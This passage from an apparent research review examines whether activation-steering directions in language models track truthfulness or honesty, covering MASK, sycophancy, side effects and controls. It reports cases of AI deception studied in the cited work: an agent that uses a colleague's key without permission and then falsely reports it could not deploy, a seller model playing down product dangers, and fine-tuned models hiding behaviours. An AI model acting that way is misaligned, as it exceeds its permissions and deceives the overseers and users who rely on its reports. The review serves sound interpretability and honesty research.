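The change averaged +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. If these are natural logarithms, a right answer that had been 10 times as probable as the wrong one became about 10.5 times as probable with a domain-specific push and 9.3 times with the general one. If the wrong answer were twice as probable as the right one, the change would have to exceed 0.69 to make the right answer more probable. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest, adjusting confidence rather than reliably flipping answers.

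The effect also depended on how confident the model already was in the right answer. On the tenth of questions where it did worst, it favoured the wrong answer, and steering barely changed that. On the tenth where it was most confident in the right answer, steering along the domain-specific directions added about 0.10, while steering along the general direction subtracted about 0.11.

This pattern helps distinguish a push towards truth from one that only sharpens the model's confidence. An ideal push towards truth would help the right answer whether or not the model already preferred it. Sharpening would multiply the model's existing preferences, making positive values of diff larger and negative values more negative. The next table uses invented values to compare a push that adds 0.05 with one that sharpens preferences by 3%.

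| Diff before steering | Change from a push towards truth | Change from sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

The domain-specific results look more like the last column. They don't quite rule out a truth direction, because on Ravfogel and colleagues' account, a real truth signal would also work by making the model more confident in its stored answers. But making a model more confident in answers it already gets right does little for an operator who wants fewer false ones.

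The way the preference grew is also a reason for caution, because effective directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer without changing that of the right one. The wrong answers came from other questions, so most were already improbable. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, "Oslo" is irrelevant as well as false, so a push towards relevant answers would also suppress it. Repeating the experiment with the model's own most probable wrong answer, such as "Sydney", would test truthfulness much better.

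It is also unclear why the general direction did harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to SimpleQA, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. This explanation fits the suspicion that the general direction is a sum of narrow ones. Pushing along such a sum changes several things at once, and some of the changes may work against each other.

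### Steering for honesty on MASK

Unlike TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, MASK can distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, because it scores a model against its own default beliefs. A steered model can therefore become more honest on MASK without gaining any knowledge.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model has done something wrong. In one, the system prompt describes a security flaw that the model missed while reviewing code, and the affected user asks about the review. The prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. They averaged the activations over the model's own replies and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish replies given under the two instructions.

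They steered only the tokens that this direction read as dishonest. Let ρ be a token's position along the direction and m the boundary between honest and dishonest. If ρ is below m, one method moves the token to a fixed point on the honest side. The other method reflects it across the boundary:

ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −2 moves to 2 and a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1. Neither method changes a token already on the honest side.

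The fixed-point method raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. None of the 50 training scenarios came from MASK, so this is good evidence that the direction affects something involved in many kinds of lie. Some earlier studies found steering for honesty weak, or weaker than prompting and fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better training scenarios and a better choice of layer.

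The same direction worked in three less familiar settings:

- **A game of deception.** In *Among Us*, "impostors" win by deceiving the "crewmates". Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed-point method and 80% with the mirror method.
- **Hidden habits.** An AI investigator had to find behaviours that fine-tuned models would not confess to. It succeeded about 80–90% of the time with this steering, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool.
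- **Emergent misalignment.** Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered a model's MASK score to 46.2%. The direction, taken from the model before that fine-tuning, raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%.

The investigator result is probably the most informative of these, because a model that only sounded more sincere wouldn't help anyone identify a specific hidden habit. The game result is weaker evidence, because anything that made the impostors play badly would also help the crewmates.

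The direction could still represent admitting fault rather than honesty. Being honest means admitting a failure in every training scenario, so a direction for admitting fault would separate the examples equally well. It would also help a model disclose hidden habits. To test this, a researcher could falsely accuse a steered model of a mistake. The model should deny the mistake if the direction represents honesty, but may well admit to it if the direction represents admitting fault.

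Obedience is another possible explanation, because the two kinds of reply also came from different instructions. Many MASK prompts push the model to lie, and a vector that acted like an added instruction to report truthfully would counteract that pressure. This hardly matters if the aim is only to reduce lying, but it matters more if the aim is to show that the model has an internal property of honesty.

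Readings along the direction are less convincing than the steering results. In Llama, activations for ordinary questions from general benchmarks fell near the boundary or on its dishonest side, though these questions involved no lying. So even when steering along this direction strongly changes a model's behaviour, a low reading doesn't mean the model is being dishonest.

### Directions that detect false reports but don't prevent them

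*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compares detection with steering in AI agents that do office tasks with simulated tools. In one episode, an agent has to deploy a software fix, but the only available key belongs to a colleague and isn't for automated use. The agent deploys the fix with that key anyway, then asks for permission as if it hadn't yet acted. It is refused and reports that it can't complete the deployment. Across 1,081 new episodes in which agents knowingly broke a rule, 70% of the reports that followed this kind of late request were false, compared with 8% of other reports.

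A linear classifier applied just before the report predicted whether it would be false, with an AUROC of 0.745 on these episodes. On held-out data from Muse, the model used for the steering tests, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.88. Fayyazi and colleagues tried pushing the activations away from the direction that predicts a false report, using several strengths, and then tried other directions.

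| Direction steered | False reports without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| World-knowledge probe | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Predictor of false reports | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Same predictor, strongest push | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Honesty direction | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Random direction, same strength as the honesty direction | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Only the honesty direction worked. Pushing along an ordinary difference-of-means direction stopped the agent from producing a report in most runs, so it couldn't be compared fairly. On the same episodes, 67% of reports were false when the model was pushed along a random direction and 45% when it was pushed along the honesty direction. Switching from the random direction to the honesty direction changed 30 reports from false to not false and 11 the other way.

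The difference lies mainly in how the researchers built the two directions. For the honesty direction, they paused each of 87 episodes just before the report and had the agent write several reports from that same state. For each episode, they subtracted the average activation over the false reports from the average over the honest ones, then averaged these differences across episodes. The episode's earlier events were the same for both groups of reports, so their effects cancelled out.

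The predictor instead compared different episodes, so it could succeed by detecting the circumstances that lead to false reports. There is some evidence that it did, since the AUROC was only 0.56 where the agent hadn't made a late request for permission. Steering against signs of those circumstances doesn't change what has happened, and there is no reason to expect it to make the report honest.

Fayyazi and colleagues also report that the predictor and the honesty direction have a cosine similarity of −0.009. This adds little, because even two versions of the predictor, fitted on different halves of the data, had a cosine similarity of −0.02. The different effects of steering are much better evidence that the directions differ.

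In a second test on 196 new episodes, steering along the honesty direction gave a similar reduction, from 0.77 to 0.52, but the share of candid reports rose only from 0.11 to 0.24. Presumably some reports stopped making false claims but still didn't disclose what the agent had done. Steering only the agent's written reasoning worked about as well as steering both the reasoning and the report, so steering seems to change what the agent considers before it reports, rather than a last-minute choice between true and false words.

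When the researchers let episodes continue after a violation, late requests for permission were rare and the lies took other forms. Steering toward honesty didn't help in those episodes, and the rate of false reports rose from 0.48 to 0.60. A refined version of the steering test also failed its planned checks, partly because steered reports were much longer. The direction may therefore be specific to one kind of lie in one model, and "honesty" may be too broad a name for it.

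### Deleting the truth directions

If a model's answer depends on a truth direction, deleting the direction should change the answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this with role-play, asking models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings for these statements also moved towards "true".

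Deleting the truth directions undid only 0% to 13% of the persona's effect on the model's answers. This suggests that the effect mostly doesn't come from a change in what the model represents as true. For example, if the persona raised agreement with a set of falsehoods from 5% to 65%, undoing 13% of that increase would bring agreement down only to about 57%.

The probes may have read the wrong position, since the model answers some tokens after the statement. Ghosh therefore fitted another truth probe at the position where the answer appears. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. So even a direction that closely tracks a model's answers may play little part in producing them.

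The results may understate the role of truth representations because deleting a probe's direction, like nullspace projection, can leave much of the information about truth in place. Ghosh used only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism.

It is also unsettled how much prompting alone moves the truth readings. In the study of models playing historical figures, it barely moved them. But in both studies, a persona could change a model's answers far more than its truth readings would explain. The deletion results also don't rule out an effect from pushing along these directions, because a model may respond to a strong push along a direction it hardly uses by itself.

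### Placing the results

The table sorts the directions by how well they detect truth or lying and by whether an intervention changed the model's output. "Reads well" means that a direction detects truth or lying well on data similar to the data used to fit it, which is a generous standard for some of these directions.

| | Intervention changes the output as intended | Little change, or change the wrong way |
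|---|---|---|
| **Reads well** | Li and colleagues' difference of means on TruthfulQA; Marks and Tegmark's truth directions; Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction; most of Ying and colleagues' domain-specific directions, slightly | Fayyazi and colleagues' predictor of false reports; Ying and colleagues' general direction; Ghosh's truth directions |
| **Reads less well or badly** | Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction; Fayyazi and colleagues' honesty direction | Random directions |

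Directions for truthfulness should be in the top left cell, but so should directions for several rival properties. The results in that cell are also different kinds of success. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's judgement of someone else's statement, and Herbster and colleagues made a model less willing to say what it doesn't believe. Li and colleagues got truer answers to questions about misconceptions, though it's unknown how much wording contributed. Only Li and colleagues' result is an increase in truthfulness in the strict sense, and the gain shrank to a few points on other datasets.

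The top right cell shows that choosing a steering direction by its AUROC can fail, because good detection didn't guarantee control in agents' reports, factual questions or role-play. Conversely, the likelihood direction in the bottom left cell moved verdicts towards TRUE but didn't reliably identify which statements were true.

A better experiment would start with a direction that has already held up in conflict cases, such as von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, and steer a model on two sets of questions. In one set, the model repeats a mistake that it also labels as true when asked. In the other, it can give the right answer but has a reason to lie. Steering towards honesty should reduce the lies but not the mistakes, while steering towards truth should reduce both.

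## What else changes when the direction is pushed?

Pushing a model along a truthfulness direction might produce more true answers only because it makes the model disagree more, hedge more or favour one answer word. A discriminant test checks for such side effects. If the direction represents truthfulness, pushing along it should raise the share of true answers without an equally large shift in agreement, caution, tone or preferred answer. Some side effects are expected, because a more truthful model would also flatter its users less, so researchers have to decide beforehand which changes truthfulness itself would cause.

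### When the right answer is usually "no"

Wrong answers to questions about misconceptions tend to be "yes". Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to 80 of them is "no". Suppose also that a push changes a random half of the model's "yes" answers to "no", regardless of whether they are correct. The table shows the number of answers before and after the push.

| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" | Accuracy |
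|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is "yes" (20) | 18 → 9 | 2 → 11 | 90% → 45% |
| Right answer is "no" (80) | 40 → 20 | 40 → 60 | 50% → 75% |

The number of correct answers rises from 58 to 69, but this isn't clearly a gain in truthfulness, because accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" halves. The average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions falls from 70% to 60%.

That average is a better measure than the total, but a change in bias can raise it too. If a model says "yes" to almost everything, making it slightly more likely to say "no" could improve the average without making it better at telling true from false. AUROC avoids this problem because lowering the model's score for "yes" by the same amount on every question doesn't change how the questions rank.

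A direction fitted on balanced examples can still steer a model better toward some answers than others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, fitted vectors on multiple-choice questions in which the desired answer appeared equally often in each position. Steering still worked better for one letter than another, or for one of "Yes" and "No" than the other, and the favored answer varied by dataset. A steering test therefore has to report results separately according to which answer is correct.

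### Splitting by the true bit

Jayabahu used such a split in the game where a model should tell allies a secret bit and tell rivals the opposite. The test compares two directions, one fitted only on conversations with allies and one fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals. Jayabahu added the same push on every rival trial and counted truthful answers separately for trials where the bit was 1 and where it was 0. A push that made the model more truthful would raise the rate of truthful answers in both groups, while a push towards answering "1" would raise it when the bit was 1 and lower it when the bit was 0.

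The results were clearest when the model had to infer the bit. When the prompt stated the bit, the models that were steered almost never told rivals the truth about a 0, so that rate had no room to fall. Before steering, Gemma-2-9B answered truthfully on 24% of trials where the inferred bit was 1 and 70% where it was 0. Pushing along the ally-only direction changed these rates at nine doses, and each time one rose and the other fell. The same happened in Qwen2.5-14B at ten of twelve doses. From the most negative moderate dose to the most positive, Qwen's rate of truthful answers rose from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1 and fell from 19% to 11% when it was 0. Pushing along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial changed the rates by at most 2 percentage points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, with no consistent sign.

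Jayabahu concludes that the ally-only push biases the model towards one value of the bit, but not that the direction is unrelated to truth. Every trial got a push of the same sign, so if the model stored the bit along this direction and used it, pushing towards "the bit is 1" would also help on one set of trials and hurt on the other. Similarly, a push towards truth along Marks and Tegmark's directions can make a model accept false statements. The opposite effects on the two sets of trials therefore rule out a general rise in truthfulness, but they don't show what the direction represents.

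The weak effect of the mixed direction is also hard to interpret. Judging from its starting rates, Gemma answered "0" to rivals on 76% of trials where the bit was 1 and 70% of trials where the bit was 0. Its answers hardly depended on the bit, so steering a direction that carried only the bit would have had little effect on them. Jayabahu also has no record of which trained version of Gemma this run steered.

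The same contrast was larger with stated bits. At layer 32 of a Gemma instructed to deceive rivals, steering along the ally-only direction moved the truthful rate for a bit of 1 between 16% and 93%. The mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%, although the bit could be read more accurately from that direction. At layer 24, a strong enough push along either direction made the model report the same bit on every trial, so its answers were always truthful for one value of the bit and always false for the other. Someone who tested only trials with a bit of 1 could have wrongly concluded that steering eliminated lying.

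### Agreeing with users who are right

Disagreeing more makes a sycophantic model more truthful when the users in the test are wrong. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (June 2026), Buchan tested what happens when they are right. Each of the 25 topics has two opposing positions. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in another. The prompt tells the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and asks whether it agrees.

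Testing both sides of an opinion also makes sycophancy easier to recognise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite view about as often, so it seems to have had a stable preference rather than a tendency to agree. But on seven topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

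Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, and added twice the result at layer 8. On the seven sycophantic topics, agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements started at 96% and fell by 14%, or by 20% when Buchan included correct statements that the model had endorsed less readily. The steered model was less willing to affirm that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism. A test that used only the false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model agreed with those less than 6% of the time before steering.

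The push reduced agreement with correct statements more under a neutral prompt than under the casual prompt, which told the model to act as a friend. At half the original strength, it lowered agreement from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual one. There was also little sycophancy to remove under the neutral prompt, since the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time before the push.

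As a control, Buchan pushed along a random direction on some of the items. The reductions in agreement with sycophantic and correct statements then differed by 7.3 points, compared with 74.6 for the real direction, so the large difference comes from the direction and not from disturbance in general. The control doesn't show how much of the drop in agreement with correct statements would also have happened with a random push.

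Buchan argues that the direction can't be a uniform push towards "no", because agreement with the two kinds of statement started at similar rates and then fell by very different amounts. But agreement rates near 100% are compatible with large differences in how strongly a model prefers "yes". If a push lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 5 on every question, a 96% chance of "yes" falls to 14%, while a 99.99% chance falls only to 98.5%. In 20 trials per statement, those two starting points would look much the same. Measuring the probabilities directly would show whether the push is uniform, but either way it isn't specific to sycophancy.

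The lack of specificity may come from Buchan's choice of contrast. A direction from disagreement to agreement includes whatever sycophantic and genuine agreement have in common. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed a separate direction for each kind of agreement in several models and datasets. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers but below 0.2 in middle layers. Contrasting sycophantic with genuine agreement in a middle layer might therefore give a more specific push. Changing the layer alone is not enough, since Buchan's direction also affected correct statements at layer 16.

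This is a case study of one model. Buchan also tried Mistral-7B, but the push lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small an effect for a useful test of side effects.

### Many behaviours at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a revised version of a 2025 benchmark called SteeringControl, looked for side effects across 18 datasets. They used five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each intervention was meant to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and they measured its effect on everything else. If yᵢ is the score on dataset i before steering and yᵢ′ the score after it, their measure of side effects is

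entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²]

where the sum covers the n datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. Changes of +0.10, −0.10 and 0 average to zero, but they give an entanglement of 0.08.

Reasoning was stable, with entanglement below 0.02 in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed much more, and in the worst of a large number of combinations, a score fell by 76%. Average entanglement for social behaviours and moral or political judgements was above 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.05 in the other two models.

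Of the steering targets, hallucination is the closest to truthfulness. Steering against it also shifted the models' agreement with left-leaning and right-leaning opinions. The shifts ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. If greater truthfulness itself changed a model's political answers, we would expect different models to move the same way. The opposite shifts suggest that the directions carried something other than truthfulness.

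Two directions can also have the same intended effect but different side effects. In Llama, steering along either a difference of means or a principal component reduced unsupported claims. The principal component also reduced contradictions of the provided text, while the difference of means increased them. A researcher who measured only unsupported claims would have missed this difference.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the push only to prompts that resembled the target cases gave a better trade-off, but steering Llama against contradictions this way still made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

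### The cost of honesty steering

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) measured what a model loses when steered towards honesty. They built a direction from 200 pairs of prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to lie or to tell the truth, and applied it in layers 10 to 15. When told to lie, the model answered honestly 20% of the time without steering, 60% when steered towards honesty and 0% when steered away from it.

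They then tested the model on MMLU's exam questions.

| Push | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards lying, strength 0.5 | 57.1% |
| None | 61.3% |
| Towards honesty, strength 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Towards honesty, strength 1.0 | 59.7% |

Pushing the model towards honesty lowered its exam accuracy by about two points. An ideal honesty direction should leave accuracy unchanged, because honesty adds no knowledge. A direction for factual truth might raise it, as Li and colleagues' directions did. Here accuracy fell whether the push was towards honesty or lying, which looks like mild general damage. It fell more with the push towards lying, which could also be partly a real effect of the direction.

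Another test had the model sell a product with known defects to a simulated buyer over three rounds of questions. In one conversation, the product was a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users. When the buyer asked about sensitive skin, the unsteered model assured them that "only a tiny fraction" had problems, while the steered model warned them in its first reply. Pushing towards honesty generally lowered the model's sales scores, although steered sellers still did better than unsteered sellers who were equally honest. The lower scores aren't evidence that the direction is something other than truthfulness, because being honest about a product's defects would lower any seller's sales.

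Huan and colleagues also warn that removing all lies would remove harmless white lies, and that a very strong push can make answers less coherent or less relevant. Incoherence is a more serious problem than lost sales for the view that the direction represents truthfulness, because greater honesty wouldn't explain it.

### Pushes that go the wrong way

Steering can also move many individual answers in the opposite direction from the average effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about its behaviour and attitudes. For each of 500 test questions per dataset, they measured how much steering changed the log of the ratio of the desired answer's probability to the undesired answer's.

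The average change was in the intended direction, but about a third of the answers moved the other way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. For example, if two-thirds of the answers move by +2 and the rest by −1, the average is still +1.

A bias toward one answer letter could explain some of these reversals. If the desired answer in a dataset is A half the time and B half the time, a push that only favoured A would move half the answers the wrong way, which matches the worst case of 50%. A direction unrelated to the behaviour could produce about the same share, so telling the two apart would require splitting the results by letter.

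Braun and colleagues found that a direction is more likely to work reliably when the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions and when the two classes overlap little along the difference of means. Directions for simple factual truth often meet the second condition, so they may be more reliable than directions for personality traits. But meeting these conditions doesn't show which property is being steered, because a direction for an answer letter could easily meet both.

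Vectors fitted with each of seven kinds of prompt had similar average effects, even though the cosine similarity between vectors fitted on the same examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Quite different directions can therefore produce the target behaviour.

### Controls that make a steering claim specific

Each control in the table deals with a different way in which steering could seem to work.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Used by |
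|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any push this large would have the same effect | Fayyazi and colleagues; Buchan, on some items |
| Both signs | The push damages the model whichever way it goes | Jayabahu; Huan and colleagues; Miao and Ungar, for stated confidence |
| Several doses | The result depends on one lucky strength | Jayabahu; Buchan; Huan and colleagues |
| Removal of a rival direction | The rival property produces the effect | Kumaran, who removed token probability from a confidence direction |
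| Scoring by answer type | The push favours one answer | Jayabahu; Buchan; Tan and colleagues |

Jayabahu's mixed direction shows why steering should be tested at several strengths. In the instructed Gemma, the truthful rate for a stated bit of 1 rose from 42% without steering to 52% as the strength increased, then fell to 43% at the highest strength. Testing only the highest strength would have suggested that steering had no effect. Buchan found a different problem, with fewer than 68% of the model's answers usable once the strength reached 4.

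Removing a rival direction is less conclusive than it sounds. In the toy model that stores truth along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), a researcher whose true examples were more formal got the blend (4, 2). Removing its component along the formality direction leaves

(4, 2) − 3 × (1, 1) = (1, −1)

This is again the logistic regression direction, and adding it still changes formality. The calculation removes formality completely only if the model stores truthfulness and formality in directions at right angles to each other. Otherwise, the researcher also has to check whether the output became less formal.

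Deletion experiments need to check whether the information is gone. When Jayabahu deleted a fitted direction, the model's answers didn't change, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from the remaining activations. Deleting up to eight directions never removed the information completely, so the unchanged answers aren't evidence that the model ignores the bit.
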